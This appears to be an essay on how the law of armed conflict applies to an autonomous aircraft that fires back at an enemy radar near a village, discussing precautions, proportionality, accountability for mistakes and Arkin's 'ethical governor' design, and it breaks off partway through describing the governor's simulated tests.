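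The enemy may also try to fool the aircraft. The October 2025 edition of the ICRC's paper lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy who knew that the aircraft automatically fired at any signal that seemed to guide a missile could put a cheap transmitter behind a clinic to draw fire there. This would be a serious breach of the enemy's own duties, but the aircraft's owner would still have to protect the patients. Once a commander has good reason to expect this trick, automatic fire near clinics is hard to call reasonable.

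### Expected harm to the villagers

The law judges an attack by the harm the attacker expected. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive.

American forces estimate this harm with a standard procedure, the collateral damage estimate methodology. It is based on the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the chance that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what the buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why software could not make the same estimate, since the method uses objective data and algorithms.

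A simple version for the radar case, with made-up figures, might work as follows. Six people live in a house 40 metres from the radar, and each is at home half the time. If each person at home has a one in ten chance of dying in the blast, the expected number of deaths is 6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. There is also a 5% chance that the missile will go astray and kill four people elsewhere in the village, which adds 0.2. The total is about 0.5, rising to about 0.8 at night, when all six are at home.

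Calculating the expected civilian harm is easy once the aircraft has the right information, which is hard to get. The aircraft can allow for the time of day, but it may not know that thirty guests have arrived at the house for a wedding. The estimate also has to include debris and secondary explosions. If a launcher is loaded with spare missiles, their explosion could do more damage to the village than the warhead that hits the launcher.

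### Precautions in 25 seconds

Article 57 requires feasible precautions, which states have interpreted as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Schmitt and Thurnher say that this requires full use of any sensors, on board or elsewhere, that would make identification more reliable. But they count the survival of the weapon system as a military consideration, so the aircraft would not have to fly over the village to improve identification if the danger outweighed the value of the extra information.

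The 25 seconds limit only the precautions taken after the launch. Days before it, planners can map villages, clinics and airports, find out when people are usually at home, and mark areas where the aircraft may not fire automatically. A commander who skipped this work could not use the missile's speed as an excuse.

Wood emphasises that attackers' legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic Rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. It means that an infantryman clearing a trench must notice things that a pilot overhead cannot see. Applied carelessly, the rule would give armies a reason to buy poor sensors. Wood answers that a system's limitations do not excuse breaking the law, and that they restrict where and when a commander may use it.

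The duty to choose the least harmful means of attack is the most important precaution in the radar case. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. The aircraft could evade the missile and report the radar's position, and people could then check who was in the village and plan a strike for an hour later. Whether the automatic shot is lawful may depend on how soon the radar could move. If the radar were still there in an hour, the delayed strike would bring much the same advantage at less risk to civilians, so the law would require it. If the radar were mounted on a truck that could leave in five minutes, the automatic shot might be the only way to hit it.

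Article 57 also governs the choice of target. If the launcher stands in open fields and the radar is beside the village, the article requires choosing the launcher, provided that striking either would give a similar military advantage. The advantage may differ, since one radar can often guide missiles from several launchers.

### When the aircraft must cancel its response

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful as partly a design requirement. Every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack when evidence from its own sensors or from outside shows that the attack is unlawful. He accepts that some weapons cannot be recalled after launch, as has always been the case.

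In the radar case, the return missile flies for 25 seconds. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers about 350 metres in that time, so it could be well outside the danger area when the aircraft fires and next to the radar when the missile arrives. A missile with a camera or a data link could turn away. Where civilian traffic is heavy, the duty to choose the least harmful means may rule out a missile that simply follows the radar signal, because it could not avoid the bus.

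If the enemy's missile misses in wartime, the aircraft does not have to cancel its response, because the enemy's radar is still a military objective. In peacetime it may have to, because force in self-defence must be necessary, and after a miss, returning fire may no longer be necessary unless another launch is imminent. The software may therefore need to respond differently to the same event in wartime and peacetime.

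The radar crew might also switch off their transmitter and drive away. The truck would remain a lawful target, but the aircraft would no longer have its location. A weapon that flew on to the last known position might hit an empty field, or a farmer who had arrived after the truck left.

### Evading, jamming and intercepting

The duty of constant care applies to evasion even though evasion isn't an attack. Jensen quotes the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous aircraft must be able to avoid civilian air traffic and must not crash into civilian objects if it loses contact with its operator. An aircraft that dived through a busy airline route to escape a missile could therefore breach Article 57 without firing at anyone.

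The legal status of jamming depends on whether it counts as violence. The word can refer to the means of warfare or to their effects, as *Attack (international humanitarian law)* explains in a legal reference work on cyber operations from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE). Jamming a military radar is normally not violent in either sense. If the same transmission also blinded an airport's landing system in fog and an airliner crashed, the effects would be violent, and a commander who could have foreseen them would have to apply the rules on attacks. Keeping to the frequencies of military radars avoids most of this risk. Schmitt and Thurnher record that by 2013 the United States had a small decoy, the MALD-J, that flew a programmed route and jammed radars by itself.

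Shooting down the missile is an attack, but it avoids most of the difficult questions. Wood points out that anti-missile systems aim at objects that can only be hostile. A missile can't surrender, be wounded or turn out to be a civilian. The system must still reliably identify the object as a missile, which it can usually do from speed and heading, and it must account for where the wreckage will fall.

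The wreckage keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance, a fragment that starts at 5,000 metres, moving horizontally at 800 metres per second, would take about 32 seconds to reach the ground and would travel about 25 km. Air resistance shortens this distance a great deal, but checking only the ground directly below the interception would not be enough. Not intercepting the missile also puts the village at risk, because the aircraft itself may crash there. In some cases, interception is the safest option for the villagers.

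### Firing at people

The uniformed crew of the radar are combatants, and the aircraft may attack them even while they are running away, but not if they have surrendered or are incapacitated. Wood thinks critics exaggerate how much a machine would have to guess at soldiers' intentions. Soldiers have to make their surrender clear, so the machine needs to recognise raised hands or a white flag.

Wounded soldiers present a more difficult problem. According to Wood, the pilot of a fast jet has almost no way of telling whether a wounded soldier can still fight, and the law does not ban air attacks for that reason. But he accepts that an autonomous weapon must be able to recognise incapacitated people, or its user must deploy it in a way that avoids the problem. For example, the user could limit it to a single strike so that it cannot kill people it has already wounded.

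This limit would matter a great deal in the radar case. The crew are probably unhurt and working inside their vehicle before the first shot, but afterwards some of the people on the ground may be unconscious or dying. An aircraft programmed to fire again at anything that moved could then kill soldiers whom Article 41 protects. The aircraft therefore needs much better information about the scene before a second shot than before the first.

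Civilians may also take part in the fighting, for example by telephoning the battery to report the aircraft's position. Wood accepts that machines would struggle to detect this kind of participation, as they would with people who act as lookouts, carry supplies or lay bombs. The presumption of civilian status protects these people in cases of doubt. Wood proposes a conservative programme that checks whether a person is armed and is using the weapon against friendly forces or legally protected people.

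The British disarmament group Article 36 is more sceptical. Its *Targeting people* (2019) argues that detecting a firearm does not make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures and location. Wood's condition that the person be using the weapon only partly answers this objection, because a frightened farmer who fires a shotgun at a low-flying drone to protect his family looks much like a fighter firing at it. A human soldier under fire might have to shoot before finding out whether the person was a farmer or a fighter, but an aircraft with no crew can usually leave instead.

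### Putting a value on military advantage

Even if the aircraft could estimate civilian harm perfectly, the estimate would not determine whether that harm was excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that the American estimation procedure only determines how senior the approving officer must be. That officer must then decide whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm.

The advantage depends on what else is happening in the war. In one of their examples, destroying a command centre in an attack that kills five civilians gives a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. Similarly, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops gives a greater advantage than destroying one far behind the front. In the radar case, the advantage would be large if forty crewed bombers had to fly past the radar that evening and small if the campaign had moved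 elsewhere, though the radar's signal would be identical in both cases.

Commentators also disagree about whether saving the aircraft counts as a military advantage. Some think the security of the attacking forces counts, while Schmitt and Thurnher say it affects only which precautions are feasible. On their view, the aircraft's price could not justify more civilian deaths at the radar site. This makes sense for a strike on the ground, but it fits interception poorly, because saving the aircraft is the whole purpose of the attack. It would be odd to conclude that shooting down an incoming missile has no military advantage.

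Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, because they do not expect machines to make robust assessments of military advantage soon. They suggest that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the limit could not be changed and destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, the commander would not use the weapon. A more flexible system could raise its limit when it detected many tanks together, or a tank heading for the front.

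Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2012, rejects this approach. In a passage that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, it argues that proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human judgement involved. They reply that the legal standard is reasonableness, not perfection, and that people also must make hurried decisions in confusing situations. In their scheme, however, people make the judgement before the attack, sometimes many hours earlier.

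### Whether values set before take-off can go out of date

Suppose a commander programs the aircraft at six in the morning. The forty bombers are due at noon, so she accepts an expected harm of up to one civilian death for attacking any radar on their route. At ten, headquarters cancels the raid, but the enemy is jamming the radio link, so nobody can update the aircraft's instructions. At eleven, the radar beside the village guides a missile towards the aircraft. The software estimates an expected harm of 0.5 deaths, which is within the limit, so the aircraft fires. Even if that estimate is accurate, the main reason for accepting any civilian deaths no longer applied once the raid was cancelled.

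Better sensors would not solve this problem. A camera might show that refugees had arrived in the village, and the software could raise its estimate of harm, but no camera can show that headquarters has changed its plan.

Schmitt and Thurnher say that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the system, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and generally the less reasonable it was to use it. They also say that commanders who expect jamming should treat the launch as their last chance to make such judgements. This risk is greatest for an aircraft sent into enemy air defences, because jamming is one of the main reasons for letting it act alone.

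One solution is to give each value an expiry time. The commander could allow one expected death until noon and none afterwards, or make the permission lapse if the aircraft received no confirmation for thirty minutes. Leys proposes a similar timer for returning a weapon to a defensive setting. An expiry time would have prevented the eleven o'clock strike only if the permission had depended on regular confirmation.

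A simpler solution is to allow automatic strikes only where the expected civilian harm is practically zero. There is nothing to weigh against the military advantage, so a change of plan cannot make the harm excessive. The aircraft could fire at a radar in an empty desert, but a person would have to approve a strike on the radar beside the village. The enemy could exploit this by parking radars near houses, though a person could still approve a strike on them.

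### Whether machines can comply

Human Rights Watch concluded in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons appeared incapable of complying with distinction and proportionality. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replied that this confuses weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, with lawful weapons that can be used unlawfully, such as rifles. He puts most autonomous weapons in the second group.

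Schmitt later applied this, with Thurnher, to two kinds of anti-personnel weapon. A weapon built for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants. A weapon built for places without civilians could be lawful even if it could not make that distinction, but they would require limits on where it could go, and arguably on how long it could operate.

People also misidentify targets, so a person's involvement does not guarantee accuracy. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. These cases do not show that a machine acting alone would have done better, since producing a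 correct altitude reading is much easier than deciding correctly whether to fire.

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but does not require a human to perform it, though this is disputed. He wants the standard to be the best possible application of the law, whether by a human or a machine. But he quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that the law's terms may be vague on purpose. A system learns from clearly labelled examples, and it is hard to see who could label thousands of past strikes as "excessive" or "not excessive". Jensen replies that none of this is an insurmountable legal obstacle, and that a state may not field a system that cannot apply the rules. This reading of the treaty is sound, but it leaves open whether anyone can build a system that can apply them.

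Wood argues for autonomous weapons by comparing them with the alternatives. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, and assumes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and, other things being equal, must. One objection is that the drone aims at those civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that in both cases the person using the weapon is attacking the command centre, and that a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all.

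His reply is persuasive for a single building that a commander has chosen. It is weaker for an aircraft that patrols a region and fires at whatever matches a profile, because the commander has not chosen a particular objective. The ICRC's central objection is that the user of such a weapon does not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. It therefore thinks commanders can assess all the possible strikes only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. It adds that software that keeps learning after activation may make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can predict the weapon's effects.

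The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what limits existing law imposes, and wants a new treaty to settle the matter. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would confine the rest to places without civilians. Under it, an automated aircraft could still intercept a missile over the open sea or strike a radar in the desert, but it could not automatically strike a radar beside a village.

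The best argument against this last restriction is Wood's comparison, since a ban could force a commander to use a more destructive weapon. In the radar case, however, the commander would rarely need one, because the aircraft can usually turn away, jam the radar or shoot at the missile, and leave the decision to attack the radar to someone who knows whether the bombers are still coming.

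## Whether the law requires a person to decide, and who answers for a mistake

Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but lawyers disagree about who those people are when an aircraft shoots back by itself.

Some hold that a person must judge each attack in its own circumstances. Others hold that a commander who knows how a system behaves decides on its later attacks when she activates it. Suppose she switches on automatic return fire at six in the morning, and at eleven the radar beside the village guides a missile towards the aircraft. On the first view, the return shot is unlawful even if it destroys the radar and harms no civilians, while on the second it is lawful if she had good enough grounds at six.

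### The wording of Article 57

The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so people have to apply the law for them. A machine can measure a signal, but a person must decide whether its source is a military objective and whether the measurement is reliable enough to act on. Advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after the attack begins. In 2019 the UN's group of government experts agreed that "human judgement is essential" to the lawful use of autonomous weapons, though its reports do not bind states.

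The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also holds that the rules on attacks impose duties on persons, not on weapons, but its conclusion is more permissive. The aircraft does not have to make a legal judgement, any more than a rifle does, as long as the person using it complies with the law. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) reason similarly in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They say the legal questions are whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and then whether the soldier or commander who activates it does so lawfully. In their view, most precautions belong to the planning of an operation, since whoever fires a single missile rarely knows enough about the rest of the operation to revise them. Choosing the settings is part of the human decision to deploy the system, and careful settings reduce the errors it can make later.

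Jensen, who thinks a machine could perform the whole analysis, draws on the Protocol's drafting history, in which delegates argued about which ranks the duties should bind. Switzerland complained that the phrase might burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and said it would apply the duties only to high commands. Austria, Sweden and others raised similar concerns. According to the official commentary, most delegations wanted a single rule that also covered close combat, where a junior officer might have to decide. The delegates clearly expected someone in the chain of command to decide, but they said little about how long before the strike that person could do so.

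Jensen also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it. A targeting cell that included a lawyer has already approved the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself. The pilot has neither gathered intelligence nor done any legal analysis. The example is a good reason not to require the last person involved to make the legal judgement. But the targeting cell had examined that particular target, whereas nobody has examined the radar that the automated aircraft attacks at eleven.

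Jensen's reading is the hardest to reconcile with the text, because "those who" naturally means people, and a machine cannot owe a legal duty. But the text does not require a decision at the last moment. The ICRC tells commanders to assess all possible strikes when they activate the system. It therefore agrees with Anderson and his co-authors about when the main human judgement happens, but disagrees about how much a commander can know at that point.

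Governments disagree about whether the law requires a person to decide. In 2019 Germany and Greece supported the view that the law requires some human control over the selection of targets. Britain said that direct human involvement in every detailed action "may not be practical or desirable under all circumstances". The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that the purpose of existing treaties is not to enhance human control "as such". With states so divided, it is difficult to argue that customary law already requires a person to approve each shot.

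### One shot, one engagement or one patrol

Article 57 applies to each "attack", so how often it applies depends on where an attack begins and ends. Suppose the aircraft patrols for eight hours, encounters three hostile radars and fires two missiles at each. It has carried out six attacks if each shot counts as an attack, three if each engagement does, and one if the whole patrol does.

Treating each shot as an attack is useful because it requires a fresh assessment before the second missile, when the crew may already be wounded. But if an attack begins only when a missile leaves the aircraft, the duties arise at eleven, when no person is taking part. Automatic return fire would then be almost impossible to use lawfully. So would a ship's automatic gun, which fires bursts at an incoming missile too quickly for anyone to assess each round.

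The ICRC prefers to treat each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, whether the system uses one strike or several at once. Each of these attacks begins when a human activates the system. The ICRC compares this to the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply when soldiers lay a mine rather than when someone steps on it. This timing means that the commander's duties apply when she can carry them out. It also means, slightly oddly, that the attack on the village radar begins at six, when the radar may still be on a truck somewhere else.

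It also means that the duty to cancel applies from six onwards. If headquarters calls off the bombing raid at ten, the attack can no longer be justified, and the commander must do everything feasible to suspend it even though the aircraft has not yet met the radar. For this reason the ICRC wants people to be able to switch these weapons off in time. A weapon that nobody can reach should disable itself once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched.

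If the whole patrol counts as one attack, the commander decides once and might use the gains from one strike to justify the harm from another. For example, two of the radars might stand in empty desert and be very important to the enemy, while the third is of little importance and striking it would probably kill a villager. The three strikes together might look proportionate even though the third alone would be excessive.

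Some states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, encourage this approach by assessing the military advantage from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts it for strikes that form part of a concerted plan, such as loitering weapons launched against several radars to breach an air defence system, but requires the attack to be a finite event with defined limits. An aircraft clearing a route for bombers might qualify, but one that only returns fire would not, because the enemy's decisions to shoot determine which radars it attacks, and its strikes have no common object. For defensive responses, the best approach is to treat each engagement as a separate attack, with a new assessment before any later shot at the same site.

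### How limits bring the decision closer to the strike

At 200 metres per second, the aircraft flies 3,600 km between six and eleven. If it can attack radars up to 20 km on either side of a route that never crosses itself, its possible targets lie in a strip of about 144,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Greece. No commander could check every village, clinic and airport there for changes during the morning. If the commander allows automatic fire only for the ten minutes when the aircraft passes the expected defences, the strip is 120 km long and covers 4,800 square kilometres. Planners could examine that area in advance and check new images of it shortly before the aircraft arrives.

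Limiting the type of target also reduces the uncertainty. A civilian lorry that soldiers borrowed in the morning may be back with its owner by the afternoon, while a fire-control radar will almost certainly still be military. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It would also limit the number of strikes in one operation, which reduces the damage if the commander has made a mistake.

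The two readings of Article 57 lead to similar results in practice when the limits are this tight. A commander who permits one shot, within ten minutes, at one type of radar in an area her staff has just examined knows nearly as much about the strike as an artillery officer who fires at a grid reference. As the interval and the area grow, it becomes less plausible that the person who activated the system decided on the strike that followed.

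### Testing the weapon before anyone relies on it

A commander can treat activation as her decision only if she knows how the system behaves. Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but Anderson, Reisner and Waxman note that both have long had their own formal reviews. Reviewers ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering or has effects that nobody can control, and they judge it by its normal or expected use.

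The expected use has to include the weather and terrain. In the 2017 article *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford, a US Army lawyer, imagines a test in which a Harpy distinguishes military targets from civilian objects 98% of the time on dry, sunny days. That result does not show how well it performs at night or in fog. Software trained on pictures of tanks in woodland may likewise use the trees to identify a tank, and then fail to recognise one in the desert. Trials against only military radars on an empty range do not show that an aircraft can ignore an airport's radar.

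Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must also understand why the system behaves as it does. The ICRC says the system's operation must be understandable, predictable and explainable. Anderson and his co-authors reply that soldiers already use equipment whose internal workings they do not understand, and that general knowledge of its capabilities and limits is enough. Their answer is reasonable for software that never changes and is used only in conditions like those of the tests. Outside those conditions, the test results are a poor guide, and an explanation of how the software chooses would be much more valuable.

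The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if its functioning changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets, including through machine learning. An overnight update to the aircraft's library of enemy radar signals would require a new review, because it changes what the aircraft will fire at. Armies at war may need such updates every few days, and a full review could take much longer. Reviewers could instead approve a fixed set of tests in advance, which every new library must pass before anyone loads it.

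Learning during flight is harder to accommodate. If ten identical aircraft each learned from their own encounters, they might respond to the same radar in ten different ways by the end of the day. Ford wants reviewers to ask whether all copies of a system receive the same training and whether they learn in the field. He recommends a review before development begins, another before the weapon enters service, and periodic reviews afterwards based on reports from its users. A simple safeguard would be to freeze the software during each mission and use recordings from the mission to improve it later.

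Mitt Regan of Georgetown University Law Center thinks the debate has focused too much on the last moments before a weapon fires. His article *It Takes a System*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), describes a weapon as a "sociotechnical system" of people, machines and institutional rules whose interactions produce the result. People can build legal limits into this system at every stage, from the first discussions through development, purchase, testing and training to the review after a mission.

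Regan's main example is the *Vincennes*. He attributes its shooting down of the Iranian airliner to a failure in the interaction between the crew and the Aegis system's interface, rather than to simple human error or a technical malfunction. People had identified faults in the interface's design earlier but had not corrected them.

The same could happen in the radar case. If engineers had filed an airport radar under the wrong heading and no tester had flown near an airport, an operator with ten seconds to approve the shot would probably approve it. Regan is therefore right that final human approval does not guarantee compliance. His approach is better at finding the causes of a disaster than at identifying who broke the law, because criminal courts convict individuals, not systems.

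### The programmer, the squadron commander and the combatant commander

In April 2002 an American F-16 bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. The US Air Force charged two pilots with manslaughter. Klein asked who would have been responsible for the deaths if the aircraft had been autonomous. He considered whether it might have been the programmers who wrote faulty identification software, the squadron's commanding officer, or the combatant commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or whether they would share responsibility. He concluded that forces should use such aircraft only in ways that make it easy to determine who is responsible.

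Accidentally bombing allied troops is not normally a war crime, because the rules of distinction and proportionality protect civilians. Domestic military law deals with such cases. To test the international rules, suppose instead that the aircraft fires back and its missile follows the wrong signal to an airport radar, killing three civilian technicians.

The programmer is unlikely to be liable under international criminal law. A war crime requires an armed conflict, and she probably wrote the code in peacetime. Ford cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no international war-crimes case in which a court held anyone liable for acts committed before the conflict began. An ordinary programming mistake would not be a war crime anyway, because simple negligence is not enough. To convict her of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor would have to show that she knew she was assisting a crime.

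The squadron commander, who activated the aircraft, is closer to the deaths. According to Ford, an operator who activates a missile that destroys an obviously civilian aircraft ten seconds later has plainly caused the deaths. But if a commander activates a system in January and it hits an airliner in April, Ford says that whether the commander caused the deaths depends on how the system was programmed, how well it could distinguish airliners, and whether the commander understood its limits.

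The prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind. Ford, following the jurist Antonio Cassese, thinks a commander who did not intend the harm can be convicted only if she was at least grossly negligent, meaning her conduct was "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". The International Criminal Court's treaty appears to require more for some crimes, such as "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. The weapon review is important evidence of the commander's state of mind. If the test report warned that the software confused airport radars with military ones, and she activated the weapon near an airport anyway, she could hardly claim the result was an accident. If the report showed no such problem, a conviction would be very unlikely.

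Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that a recent case shows how badly these rules fit. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," he writes, and he expects that a commander whose system kills unforeseeably and unobserved would probably escape prosecution. The example is less clear than he suggests, because if the tanks served only civilians, the operators had chosen an unlawful target before take-off, and a court could examine that choice without knowing what the drone later detected. His argument is stronger for cases in which the operators chose a lawful target and the drone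 hit something else.

Command responsibility is a separate form of liability that punishes superiors for failing to control their subordinates. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know of it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. An aircraft fits the subordinate's role poorly because it cannot commit a crime or be punished. Ford notes that courts have accepted a military unit as the subordinate without naming individual soldiers, but a unit still consists of people. He concludes that a machine capable of disobeying would fall outside the relationship that the doctrine requires.

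The combatant commander could still be liable under the doctrine if he knew that squadrons below him were recklessly activating the aircraft near airports and did nothing to stop them. Knowing that the aircraft occasionally made mistakes would not be enough, because the tribunal held that awareness of "any kind of risk, however low" does not create criminal responsibility.

State responsibility is simpler because it generally does not depend on anyone's guilty mind. Under rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Ford suggests treating the aircraft as an entity that the state has empowered to act. This seems unnecessary, since the armed forces chose to use the aircraft, just as they choose to use a bomb. A state that has broken its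 obligations must stop the unlawful conduct and make full reparation.

This is hard to enforce because the International Court of Justice and national courts often lack jurisdiction. The technicians' families would also have to show that the state broke a rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the error was unforeseeable, the strike may have been lawful, and the state might owe the families nothing.

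### Where a gap remains

Jensen thinks there is no accountability gap if Article 57 covers everyone from strategic commanders to those who research, produce and approve the weapon. This shows that many people may have duties, but not that anyone can be punished for breaching them. But the absence of a conviction does not prove that there is a gap, because a human pilot who made a reasonable mistake would not be convicted either.

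The gap in accountability appears when responsibility is divided among several people. Suppose an engineer used an old list of radar signals, a tester skipped the airport trials, a planner drew the permitted area slightly too large, and the commander did not read the annex that mentioned airports. Each was a little careless, and together they caused three deaths, but perhaps none was grossly negligent. They would be much harder to prosecute than a pilot who had ignored several warnings.

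Missing evidence can have the same effect, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out for drones that fly without a radio link.

Administrative measures could fill much of this gap. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson's proposal to rely more on military inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and institutional reforms, which do not require proof of criminal intent. After an inquiry, the military could reprimand the planner, retrain the testers and ground the aircraft until engineers had corrected the list. An inquiry would work best if the aircraft kept the kind of recording Leys proposes and one named officer signed for each activation, including its area, duration and permitted targets.

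Crootof's scheme of payment without blame suits this kind of accident because it would help the families even when nobody was at fault. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants companies to be liable for the systems they build. He complains that the UN expert group's draft rules give companies no responsibility, but the ICRC regards the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Clearance and veto

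Klein proposed two arrangements that would keep an identifiable person involved. One adapts the "kill box", a three-dimensional area in which aircraft may engage properly identified targets after receiving clearance. A forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto targets near friendly troops, finds the enemy positions before the drone arrives and checks that friendly forces are far enough away. The drone then receives the target data and permission to fire. Klein recommended this arrangement for when the two sides are close together. Responsibility is about as clear as it is with a crewed aircraft, because someone has approved the target.

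This works well for a radar that scouts have already found, but not for one that nobody knew about until it guided a missile. Clearing the whole box in advance would let the aircraft return fire immediately, but the controller would then have approved an area rather than a target. Klein acknowledged that some people would not call his version autonomous.

Under his other arrangement, "command by negation", military personnel watch the aircraft's choices from a control station and override them if it seems about to attack the wrong target. Klein thought this suitable when friendly and enemy forces are far apart. He conceded that it requires a data link, which the enemy might jam, and that it gives up one of the main advantages of autonomy.

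Responsibility is less clear when a supervisor can veto a shot than when a controller must clear it. A controller who clears the wrong target has made a choice that others can examine. A supervisor who fails to stop a shot may have been inattentive, trusted the machine too much, or had only three seconds to notice the mistake. Experiments can test whether people are able to use a veto in time. If they are not, it would be unfair to blame the supervisor, and responsibility should fall on the commander who relied on a safeguard that did not work.

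## Attempts to write the law of armed conflict into software

When nobody has time to examine the target, any legal check between the enemy's launch and the return shot has to run on board the aircraft. The best-known design for such a check is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the late 2000s. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office gave Arkin's project a three-year grant of $300,000. The plan was to survey soldiers, roboticists and policy makers in the first year, design the system in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

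Arkin's governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. In Arkin's design, the software's behavioural controller proposes actions, such as firing at a convoy. The governor stands between the controller and the weapons, and can let a lethal action through, change the weapon or the aim point, or block the action and report the reason to the operator and the planning software.

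### The governor's checks

The governor stores each rule as a short record containing the rule's origin, a plain-language description, a switch that turns the rule on or off for the mission, and a logical condition. For example, the rule protecting cultural property blocks an attack if the software has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of armed conflict stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Each mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory.

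Every rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. The law supplies only prohibitions, while rules of engagement can supply both. Before the aircraft fires, the software works through these steps:

1. It confirms that the aircraft has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need, and that a person has accepted responsibility.
2. It checks how certain the identification is. The sensors give each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. Planners set a minimum certainty, τ, before the mission. If λ is below τ, the aircraft may not fire, but it could manoeuvre for a better look.
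3. It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the shot. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It looks for an obligation to fire. If there is none, the aircraft continues its mission without firing.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of expected harm.

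The aircraft therefore fires only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the search in the last step succeeds.

Requiring an obligation to fire is unusual. Rules of engagement often permit soldiers to fire without ordering them to, so a soldier can choose not to. The governor does not treat any shot as optional. It blocks any shot that nobody has ordered, and a shot that passes every check goes ahead.

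The search starts with the most effective weapon. For each release position from which that weapon would still destroy the target, the software checks the prohibitions again and estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties. It keeps the position with the least harm. If even that is too much for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, the aircraft does not fire. The prototype used these limits, which its designers made up for the demonstration:

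| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the architecture as a combination of rights-based rules and a utilitarian calculation. The value of a target can never outweigh a prohibition, but it can outweigh civilian harm that no prohibition covers. The last row of the table is legally doubtful because "high", as the top category, has no upper limit, while the law limits civilian harm for every target, however important.

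### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's group tested the prototype on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 guided bombs. The drone could attack only inside two designated zones, where the targets had a military necessity of 2. The group set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate.

In the first zone, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposed attacking them. The software counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack.

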